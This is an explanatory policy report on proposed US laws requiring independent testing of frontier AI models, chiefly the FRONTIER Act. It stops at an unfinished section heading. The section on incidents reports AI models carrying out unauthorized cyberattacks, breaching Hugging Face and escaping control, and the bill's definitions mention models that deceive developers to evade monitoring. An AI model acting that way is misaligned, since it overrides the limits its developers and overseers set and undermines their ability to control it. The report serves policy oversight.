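# Independent testing of advanced AI models in the Democratic agenda for the 2027 US Congress

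## What Democrats announced after the November 2026 election

Independent testing means that someone other than an AI model's developer examines what the model can do or whether its safeguards work. No US federal law requires it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and within days some of them said they would introduce bills to require such testing. There are several competing bill texts and outlines, some with Republican co-authors. The new Congress convenes in January 2027.

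Reuters set out the plan on 6 November, in a story by Courtney Rozen that also ran in the insurance press, as Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates told Rozen that Democrats would introduce bills on three subjects: the effect of data centers on electricity prices, independent testing of advanced AI systems, and the liability of AI companies for harm their products cause. Rozen put no name to that statement, and some of the people behind it (the advocates) hold no office. The members whom Rozen did name committed themselves to rather less:

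- Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is the only one with a testing bill. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, said she would push legislation requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and would also pursue legislation on liability. Her text for the first purpose is the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Department would license private evaluators.
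- Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, who then expected to become majority leader, had spoken at an event in Washington the day before. The priority he mentioned was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Rozen reported nothing from him about testing.
- Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", which could mean almost anything.
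- Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted AI executives to testify under oath.
- Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers.

So as of 6 November one congressional office, speaking through an aide, had tied itself publicly to a testing requirement.

Not all of Rozen's sources expected quick success. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and any bill is unlikely to pass while he is in office. Some Democrats and advocates described the committees Democrats are about to control as a platform for advancing proposals, compelling testimony and building support for action in case an AI system does real harm. On that view, a testing bill is partly preparation for such an event. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the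 financial firm Raymond James, was more optimistic. He called the probability of legislation "much higher than people anticipate", arguing that a crisis could overcome the president's opposition.

Voters had given the party some reason to talk about AI. In a Reuters poll in October, most respondents wanted new regulation and thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. That result is weak evidence of support for testing, because it combines AI models with data centers and counts a voter angry about an electricity bill the same as one worried about bioweapons. This may explain Schumer's choice of topic on 5 November.

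### Evaluations, audits and safety frameworks

Politicians use "testing", "evaluation" and "auditing" more or less interchangeably. The words refer to different activities, and a law could require one without the others.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The company has already published a safety framework, which sets out its procedures for finding, judging and reducing severe risks. Under one of the framework's rules, if a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until its filters reliably block that help.

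An evaluation tests the model. The testers might give it a few hundred problems in laboratory planning, first with the filters off, to learn how much it knows, and then with the filters on, to learn whether a determined user can get around them.

An audit examines the company, checking whether it ran the test its framework promised, ran it on the version it later released, and gave the score to the people who approved the release. A competent auditor could establish all of this from records and interviews, without using the model.

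An audit of whether a company followed its safety framework and a test of the model itself can give opposite answers about the same release. A company that wrote itself an easy framework might follow it fully, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Another might skip half of its own procedures and, by luck, release a harmless one. The phrase "against safety standards" in Grubar's description matters because somebody has to write those standards. If the developer writes them, an outside check can only show whether the developer followed its own rules.

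Who does the testing also matters. The developer's own staff know the model best and can test it at every stage of training, but their employer loses money if the results are bad. A private outside tester has less at stake in the release, but it sees only what the developer or the law lets it see, and it has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it. A government body can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and, if Congress grants it the power, demand access. It also answers to an administration that has its own plans for the industry. The main federal testing body at present is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST.

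The terms "auditor" and "evaluator" are easily interchanged, as they were in the announcement of an older bill, the VET AI Act, by Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado in July 2024. His office's headline was *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, but the text below it used the term "third-party evaluators" for the same outsiders, in describing guidelines that NIST would write for certifying them.

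### Schumer, Van Hollen and a testing mandate

The Senate majority leader has a large say in which bills reach the floor, so the leader's view of compulsory testing matters more than most. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the post on 12 November and lost on 1 December. The two men align on most issues, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Van Hollen has been far more explicit than Schumer about testing.

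Van Hollen made AI a central theme of his campaign. At a news conference on 19 November, he called for mandatory safeguards, liability when AI products cause harm, and changes to Senate procedure to stop corporate opponents from stalling a bill indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). In a video the same month, he asked for "mandatory and independent third-party evaluation of these companies" (transcribed in WKIK, *Van Hollen Calls on Senate to Act on AI*). He also wanted penalties for putting people at risk, which would presumably apply to a developer before anyone was harmed.

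The fullest version came in an exchange of letters. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates that the next leader should have "a day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked for policies to support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem", action on cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI. Congress could support independent evaluators through grants, standards and a certification scheme without requiring developers to use them.

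Van Hollen's reply, dated 22 November, went further. He listed, among the bills he would move "immediately", one to require "mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies' models and practices", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026). "Models and practices" covers both evaluation and audit, so his wording is broader than the wording Grubar gave Reuters for Trahan's bill. Van Hollen also wanted developers to be accountable for risks from internal development and from models they never intend to release. Testing models only at public release would miss those risks.

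He thought the Senate should work to enact basic safety measures in the first 100 days, an ambitious timetable that Bot Mutiny fairly calls a goal and not a deadline. The letter contains no bill text and names no enforcement agency or penalty. It also doesn't define which companies count as "leading", so nobody can say how many developers the mandate would bind. The plan also includes a bipartisan joint committee and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which would give Congress technical advice independent of the executive branch.

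Schumer's record is longer but less definite. In 2023, when he was last majority leader, he convened nine "AI insight forums" with people from industry, labor, civil rights groups and universities. He and three other senators later published a policy roadmap. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy center and objected at the time, still consider it a serious mistake that he did so much of this work in private.

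In September 2026 Schumer returned to the subject of testing. He asked administration officials to brief all senators on the framework for testing frontier models before deployment, the controls that keep advanced chips from China, and the defense of hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a staff report on FingerLakes1.com. He complained that the testing framework was not public. "Innovation must be coupled with serious guardrails", he said, adding that Congress might have to act if the administration did not. His statement included no legislative proposal. In a Senate floor speech later that week, he urged Trump to restrict China's access to advanced American chips, according to *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026).

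After Van Hollen's letter appeared, a spokesperson for Schumer told Giella (2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*) that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an agenda that could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks AI poses to national security, workers and consumers. The statement does not mention testing, evaluation or audits. Schumer does not seem to have published his own reply to Hickenlooper.

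As of early December 2026, Schumer does not appear to have endorsed a testing mandate. He has asked how the government tests models, but he may want either a law or just a better briefing. His silence on a mandate may be tactical. The spokesperson said the agenda would draw on work from across the caucus, and a leader who has to assemble a majority has little to gain from choosing one bill in November. On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The Reuters story does not amount to a commitment from Schumer, who will run the Senate's calendar.

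### The voluntary framework now in place

A testing law would follow Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026. The order calls for a "voluntary framework" under which the federal government gets access to top models up to 30 days before their release. It explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement, as the legal publication Lawfare noted in October 2026 in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

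Democrats objected first to testing being "voluntary", since a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline to be tested. Don Beyer of Virginia, who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, said in a statement titled *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order* that companies could go on releasing powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation".

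The administration then showed that it could stop a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026), so the order forced it to withdraw both models. The department fully lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models came back the next day. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare argues that the result amounts to a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

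That seems to describe the developers' incentives correctly. A company that has watched a competitor lose its two best products for more than two weeks will think hard before declining a "voluntary" review. But it is an odd sort of license, because the government has published no standard for applicants to meet.

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, raised this point in a letter to the administration on 3 August. In the passages released by Senator Warner's office (2026), they accepted that the Commerce Department may have been responding to real security concerns, but argued that even a justified intervention does damage if the standards behind it are opaque or unpredictable. They were mainly concerned about commercial damage, because customers who fear losing an American model overnight may adopt Chinese ones as a hedge, particularly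 open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), released by Senator Gillibrand's office, said that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework" and called for one that is public, durable and technically grounded. In the meantime, it requested an unclassified account of current policy within 30 days.

According to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Schumer was still complaining in mid-September that the administration's AI testing framework was secret, and Democrats were still pressing the White House for it on 6 October. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, The Information reported that month in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework". Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government tests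 for, what result would lead it to object, or who decides.

Beyer objects that the system is too weak because a company can skip it. The five senators object mainly that it is too arbitrary because a company cannot know what will satisfy it. A law requiring every large developer to pass a published test would answer both complaints, but they could also lead to different bills. Someone who cares mostly about predictability will want a short list of fixed criteria and a quick decision, while someone who cares mostly about danger will want testers to have room to follow up on whatever they find and officials to have the power to say no.

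### The incidents behind the demand

A run of incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions turned this from a procedural dispute into an election-year subject. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) said that frontier models had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks", which raised the fear of systems that evade human control altogether. The Washington Examiner reported that senators were already citing one case in August as one of their reasons for wanting oversight. In that case, OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers.

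By September the incidents had become central to a lobbying campaign. On the 16th, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (cases involving several AI agents at once) and whistleblower accounts. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for mandatory independent audits. They also accused developers of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

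In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and to report cases in which their AI tools had taken actions that the designers did not intend. Democrats were then in the minority and could not compel the companies to answer, but from January they will control the committees that have that power.

The incidents make a good case for some kind of outside scrutiny, but a less obvious one for testing just before public release, as the executive order does. A test at release comes too late if a model causes trouble while its developer is still using it internally. ARI and its co-signers saw this and asked for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment. When a model gets into someone else's computers, at least two things may have gone wrong. The model was able and disposed to do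 it, which an evaluation might have revealed, and the developer failed to contain it, which is more a matter for an audit of the company's security. Van Hollen's "models and practices" would cover both failures. Grubar mentioned only the evaluation of models, but that was an aide's one-line summary of a bill, and the text of the FRONTIER Act would require much more of the largest developers.

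## The FRONTIER Act: evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department

Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put the largest AI developers under continuing review by a private evaluator with a government license. (The name is short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.) Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the 74-page bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Trahan's office summarized a revision on 19 November, but only the July version has legal text, with definitions, deadlines and penalties.

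### From the June draft to H.R. 9925

The bill began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan released in early June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Besides frontier models, the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

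The draft already had the later bill's main idea. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office defines "independent verification organization" (IVO), the private evaluator, and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the standard that evaluators would apply. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would also have written CAISI, a government tester, into law, under a director who would oversee evaluations of American and competitors' AI systems. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for this work for fiscal years 2027 to 2029.

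Most of the attention went to a provision in the draft that would have displaced some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. In an endorsement published by Lori Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall, director of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, called the speed "astounding" and credited the sponsors with "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added".

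The July text also drops CAISI and the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to losing those protections and to the bill's limits on state law. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the omission is strange because the bill sets up a confidential channel for any member of the public, including a developer's employee, to report a safety incident, but does not stop the developer from firing that employee.

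The bill then stalled. In August one of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Trahan, Beyer, Obernolte and seven other members wrote to House leaders asking them to move AI legislation "before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. H.R. 9925 was not among them, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in September as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

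### Three tiers of developer

The July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), divides developers into tiers, first by the computing power that goes into their models and then by money. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any entity that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, at or before release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
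| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

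The dollar amounts are three-year totals that include affiliated companies, so the top tier starts at an average of about $1.7 billion in revenue a year. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that had spent $8 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, however capable its model was. It would have to report incidents to the government, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor.

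A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the scheme and could raise any of these thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

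The act defines "catastrophic risk" fairly narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal $2 billion would not meet the definition, because the losses would not come from a single incident.

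Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), loss of control of a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

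### The yearly audit and the continuing assessment

The bill requires large developers to undergo a compliance audit, and very large developers to undergo both that audit and an assessment by an IVO. News coverage tends to treat these two outside checks as one.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The developer picks the auditor, who needs relevant expertise but no license. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems, although the developer may insist on security measures, such as banning the copying of documents or requiring the auditor to read them all on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

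An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and everything done under it are good enough. Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model as long as novices using it complete fewer than 80% of the steps needed to make a certain pathogen. The developer measures 70% and releases the model. An auditor would confirm that the developer took the measurement and obeyed its limit, while an IVO would have to judge whether 80% was a sensible limit and whether the experiment was any good.

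The IVO's work is also more frequent. It decides how often to report, but at least every six months, and it must cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as public releases. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate over the wording first. A fixed exchange follows:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes.
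- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate.
- Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for example after an incident or to check that a fix has worked.

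The bill does not plainly require developers to carry out the fixes. A developer can face penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, refuses access, misses a report or misstates something important in one. A bad assessment is not a violation and, on a natural reading, neither is responding to it with weak promises. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this phrase is in a list of rules for IVOs, so it may refer to the evaluators' failings and not the developers'. If a very large developer's safeguards were found inadequate, the government would learn of it and the public would learn most of it, but the July text offers few measures stronger than publicity but short of an emergency order.

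### How an evaluator would get and lose a license

Congress would not set the methods for the assessment, and the Commerce Department would set only minimum requirements. Would-be evaluators would propose the rest themselves:

1. The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to write licensing regulations. They must cover conflicts of interest, disclosure of the evaluators' funding, and minimum requirements for assessments.
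2. An applicant submits a plan. It names the benchmarks, metrics and methods that the applicant would use, explains how these will keep up with the technology, and sets out how the applicant would prescribe fixes and check them. It also lists subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the staff.
3. The Under Secretary may grant a license only after finding that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise.
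4. A very large developer hires one of the licensed IVOs. The IVO may hand specialized parts of the work (biological testing, say) to a subcontractor but remains responsible for them.
5. The Under Secretary must revoke the license on certain findings: that the plan was misleading, that the IVO strayed from it in a way that damaged its work, that the IVO has lost its independence, that its methods are obsolete, or that models it verified turned out not to meet the standard.

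An IVO keeps its license despite the last of these if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its concerns in writing. It could also lead IVOs to recommend many minor fixes along with the important ones, since a longer list protects them better.

The license matters more because an IVO would be immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This seems to be a deliberate tradeoff. Few firms would risk a billion-dollar liability for an assessment fee, so without immunity there might be no IVOs. But immunity also removes the threat of a lawsuit, which normally helps keep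 auditors careful.

The scheme would take effect slowly. A very large developer's duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client, or 90 days after the developer enters the tier, whichever is later. If a president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the regulations would be due on 28 December. If the first license came on 1 April 2028, developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire an IVO. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license, so a Commerce Department that disliked the scheme could delay it for a long time by licensing nobody. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

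### Measuring benefits against catastrophe

An IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. It gives no formula, but the obvious reading is a comparison of expected values. The IVO would multiply each possible benefit by its probability and add up the results, do the same for the possible catastrophes with the safeguards in place, and see which total is larger.

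A hypothetical model will bring its users $20 billion of benefits in a year, and its only catastrophic risk is an engineered epidemic that would kill a million people. US agencies value a life at very roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so the epidemic would cost $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the model raises the probability of the epidemic that year by less than 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500.

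Nobody can currently measure that probability well enough to say whether it is above or below one in 500. An IVO could measure how much better novices do in the laboratory with the model's help, or how many attempts it takes to get past the filters. To turn those results into a probability, it would also need to know how many people want to start an epidemic, how competent they are, what they could do without the model and how well hospitals and public health agencies would respond. Two careful IVOs could estimate one in 50 and one in 50,000 from the same test results, and so reach opposite verdicts. The benefits are also hard to estimate, especially before release.

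Better estimates would leave other problems with the test:

- It lets a more useful model be more dangerous. If the model in the example brought $200 billion of benefits, the permitted probability would rise to one in 50. Most of the benefits would go to the developer and its customers, while the epidemic would kill people who had never used the model.
- It doesn't require cheap precautions. If benefits already exceed the risk, mitigation is "acceptable" even if another $1 million filter would cut the remaining risk in half.
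- It leaves open what the benefits are compared with. If users could get $18 billion of the same benefits from last year's model, the new one adds only $2 billion, and the permitted probability falls to one in 5,000.

The sponsors still had some reason to choose this test. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would prohibit every frontier model, because nobody can prove that the risk is zero. A fixed score on a fixed benchmark would be easy to check but out of date within months. IVOs would most likely keep the comparison as a statement of purpose and work with substitutes, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice. The Under Secretary could impose some consistency through the minimum requirements for assessments. Congress would then have left a Commerce Department official and a few private firms to decide how much risk is too much.

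### Whether anyone must test the model

The July text defines an assessment as a review of the adequacy of a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation of detected risks, all of which are company practices. An IVO could in principle meet this definition by reading the developer's own test results and interviewing its staff, without running the model. The text therefore does not quite require the model evaluation that Grubar described to Reuters.

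Several other provisions do seem to imply testing. A license applicant has to name its "benchmarks", which suggests more than a review of paperwork. The IVO can demand access to systems as well as records. The grounds for revoking a license mention "models verified by the IVO", and the duty to refer an imminent danger to the secretary of commerce depends on a finding that the model itself falls short. It would also be difficult to judge whether a filter works without trying to get past it. All large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they use a third party to assess whether a model will cross their risk thresholds and how well their safeguards work. That comes close to requiring outside evaluation, but it sets no minimum for how thorough the evaluation must be.

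The July bill requires an outside review of safeguards and allows tests of the model. The Under Secretary would decide whether those tests are compulsory by setting the minimum requirements and choosing which plans to approve. That official could refuse to license anyone who didn't test models directly, or could accept a document review.

The FRONTIER Act would not require a very large developer to get an IVO's approval before releasing a model, or to tell the IVO that a release is coming. The developer would have to publish its own report on the model by the day of release, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under its framework and the extent to which a third party took part. If the IVO delivered its last report in March, a model released in June might not appear in an IVO's regular report until September.

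### From a release to an emergency order

The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An imaginary company, Larkfield, shows how a case might reach that point. Larkfield has earned $12 billion and spent $30 billion on AI development in the past three years, which puts it in the top tier. It has registered, published its safety framework and hired an IVO, which found its safeguards acceptable in March 2030. Its engineers have used a new model internally since April, and Larkfield has described the risks of that use in its quarterly summary to the Under Secretary.

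On 3 June, Larkfield releases the model and publishes its report. A week later the IVO's testers find a short prompt that gets past the filters every time. The model then gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, and that help is not available elsewhere.

If the IVO concludes only that its March finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary. Larkfield then has seven days to tell the IVO how it will fix the problem, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of that plan. The Under Secretary must have the plan and the opinion within 21 days after Larkfield receives the report. The process could take four weeks, during which the model may stay on sale.

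If the IVO concludes that the model fails the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, things can move much faster:

- **10 June.** The IVO reaches that conclusion. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.
- **13 June.** The referral arrives. The secretary has to consider an emergency order but doesn't have to issue one, and has no deadline for deciding.
- **15 June.** The secretary serves a provisional order that suspends public access to the model. It takes effect at once. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip that step by explaining in writing why the danger is too pressing.
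- **25 June.** This is Larkfield's last day to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **25 July.** If Larkfield waited until the last day to ask, the secretary's decision is due by now.
- **30 July.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days. To keep the model off the market, the secretary must have replaced it with a final order, based on a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.

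A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. If Larkfield fixes its filters and meets the order's conditions, the secretary must lift the order. The company can apply to have it lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

Larkfield would find it hard to get help from a court in the first weeks, because judges could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order was final, Larkfield could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing suit wouldn't suspend the order.

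Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million, with each day counting as a new violation. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the secretary decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

The secretary can act without a referral from an IVO, and the power covers frontier developers in all three tiers. But a smaller developer would have no IVO looking for the prompt. If its own staff found it, they might not have to report it, because the bill's list of critical safety incidents doesn't include a weakness in the filters that nobody has yet exploited.

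The trigger for an order may also be looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the disaster itself could be years away. A secretary who took that reading could restrict almost any model with serious weapons knowledge and weak filters. Unlike the IVO, the secretary also doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, but the sponsors could settle the matter by rewriting one sentence.

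The same section also limits the government. It would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an order made in any other way. This partly addresses the five Democratic senators' complaint about arbitrary intervention, but the limit might not apply if officials gave an ordinary export-control reason for another order like the one against Anthropic.

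### The November revision

One criticism of the July bill is that it barely sets up the office that would carry it out. The bill establishes the position of Under Secretary for AI Security only in its list of definitions, which says the commerce secretary will appoint this person. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. No section creates an office, authorizes money for it or gives it special powers to hire technical staff. The office could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

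The criticism is fair, because the workload is large even though the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to write rules for safety frameworks, for licensing IVOs and for deciding when a developer has changed a model enough to need a new report, and build secure channels for incident reports. Reviewing license applications would then require someone who can judge whether a proposed method of testing for biological or cyber risk is any good. People with those skills are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than the civil service does. The June draft had dealt with part of this problem by providing $100 million a year and an exemption from normal federal pay scales.

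Trahan's office released a summary of a new version on 19 November, under the title *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*. In the announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, the office promised that the full bill text would follow. The revision is therefore known only from a summary, and summaries leave out the exceptions and deadlines that determine how a rule works.

In the new version, an Office of AI Security would run the scheme under a Senate-confirmed head. This answers the most basic part of the criticism, since there would now be an actual office, and senators could question its leader before handing over so much discretion. But if confirmation took eight months, a 180-day deadline for regulations would pass with nobody in charge. The head would also need staff, and it won't be clear until the full text is available whether the new version restores the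 money and hiring powers from June.

The other main changes concern the evaluators and what happens after they find a problem:

- **Guaranteed access.** In July, IVOs already had a right to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work, but a developer could argue about what was necessary, and the list didn't mention the model. A guarantee would make the most difference if it clearly covered the model itself, with its safeguards switched off as well as on.
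- **Government assignment.** In July, a very large developer would have chosen its own IVO from those with a license. If the government assigns evaluators, a developer can't shop for the one with the most forgiving way of weighing benefits against risks.
- **Corrective orders.** These would fill the gap in the July text between a recommendation and an emergency. In Larkfield's case, the government could presumably order the company to repair its filters without first declaring an imminent catastrophic risk. The full text would have to settle who issues such an order, how quickly a developer must obey it and whether it can appeal.

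Together these changes would give the government considerably more control over a scheme that, in July, left much to private contracts. They may also make it harder to keep Republican support. Obernolte was the lead sponsor in July, and two other Republicans backed the bill, but the November announcement referred to the revision as Trahan's, calling it "her updated" Act. As of early December 2026, Trahan does not appear to have published the full text, and neither Obernolte nor any other Republican appears to have endorsed the changes. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to introduce a new bill, with or without a Republican partner.

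## Cantwell's framework, Warner's bill and the SAFE AI Act: three plans for federal oversight

Private firms would do most of the examining under the FRONTIER Act, while three other plans would give federal agencies a larger share. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote a 47-page bill in July 2026, and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington published a framework of principles on 7 October. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released a discussion draft by early December. The three plans differ most over what should happen when a model performs badly.

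| | Warner's bill (July) | Cantwell's framework (October) | SAFE AI Act draft (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The National Security Agency (NSA), other agencies, researchers and infrastructure companies | Federal agencies and private groups | Government evaluators inside the company |
| When | In the three weeks before release | "Continuous" | Before internal use and before release |
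| Compulsory? | The developer must hand over the model; nobody has to test it | Yes | Yes |
| After a bad result | Voluntary guidance | Undecided | The commerce secretary can block the release |
| Who decides | NIST reports violations; the attorney general enforces | NIST sets standards; the enforcer is undecided | The Commerce Department, including CAISI |

### Cantwell's principles

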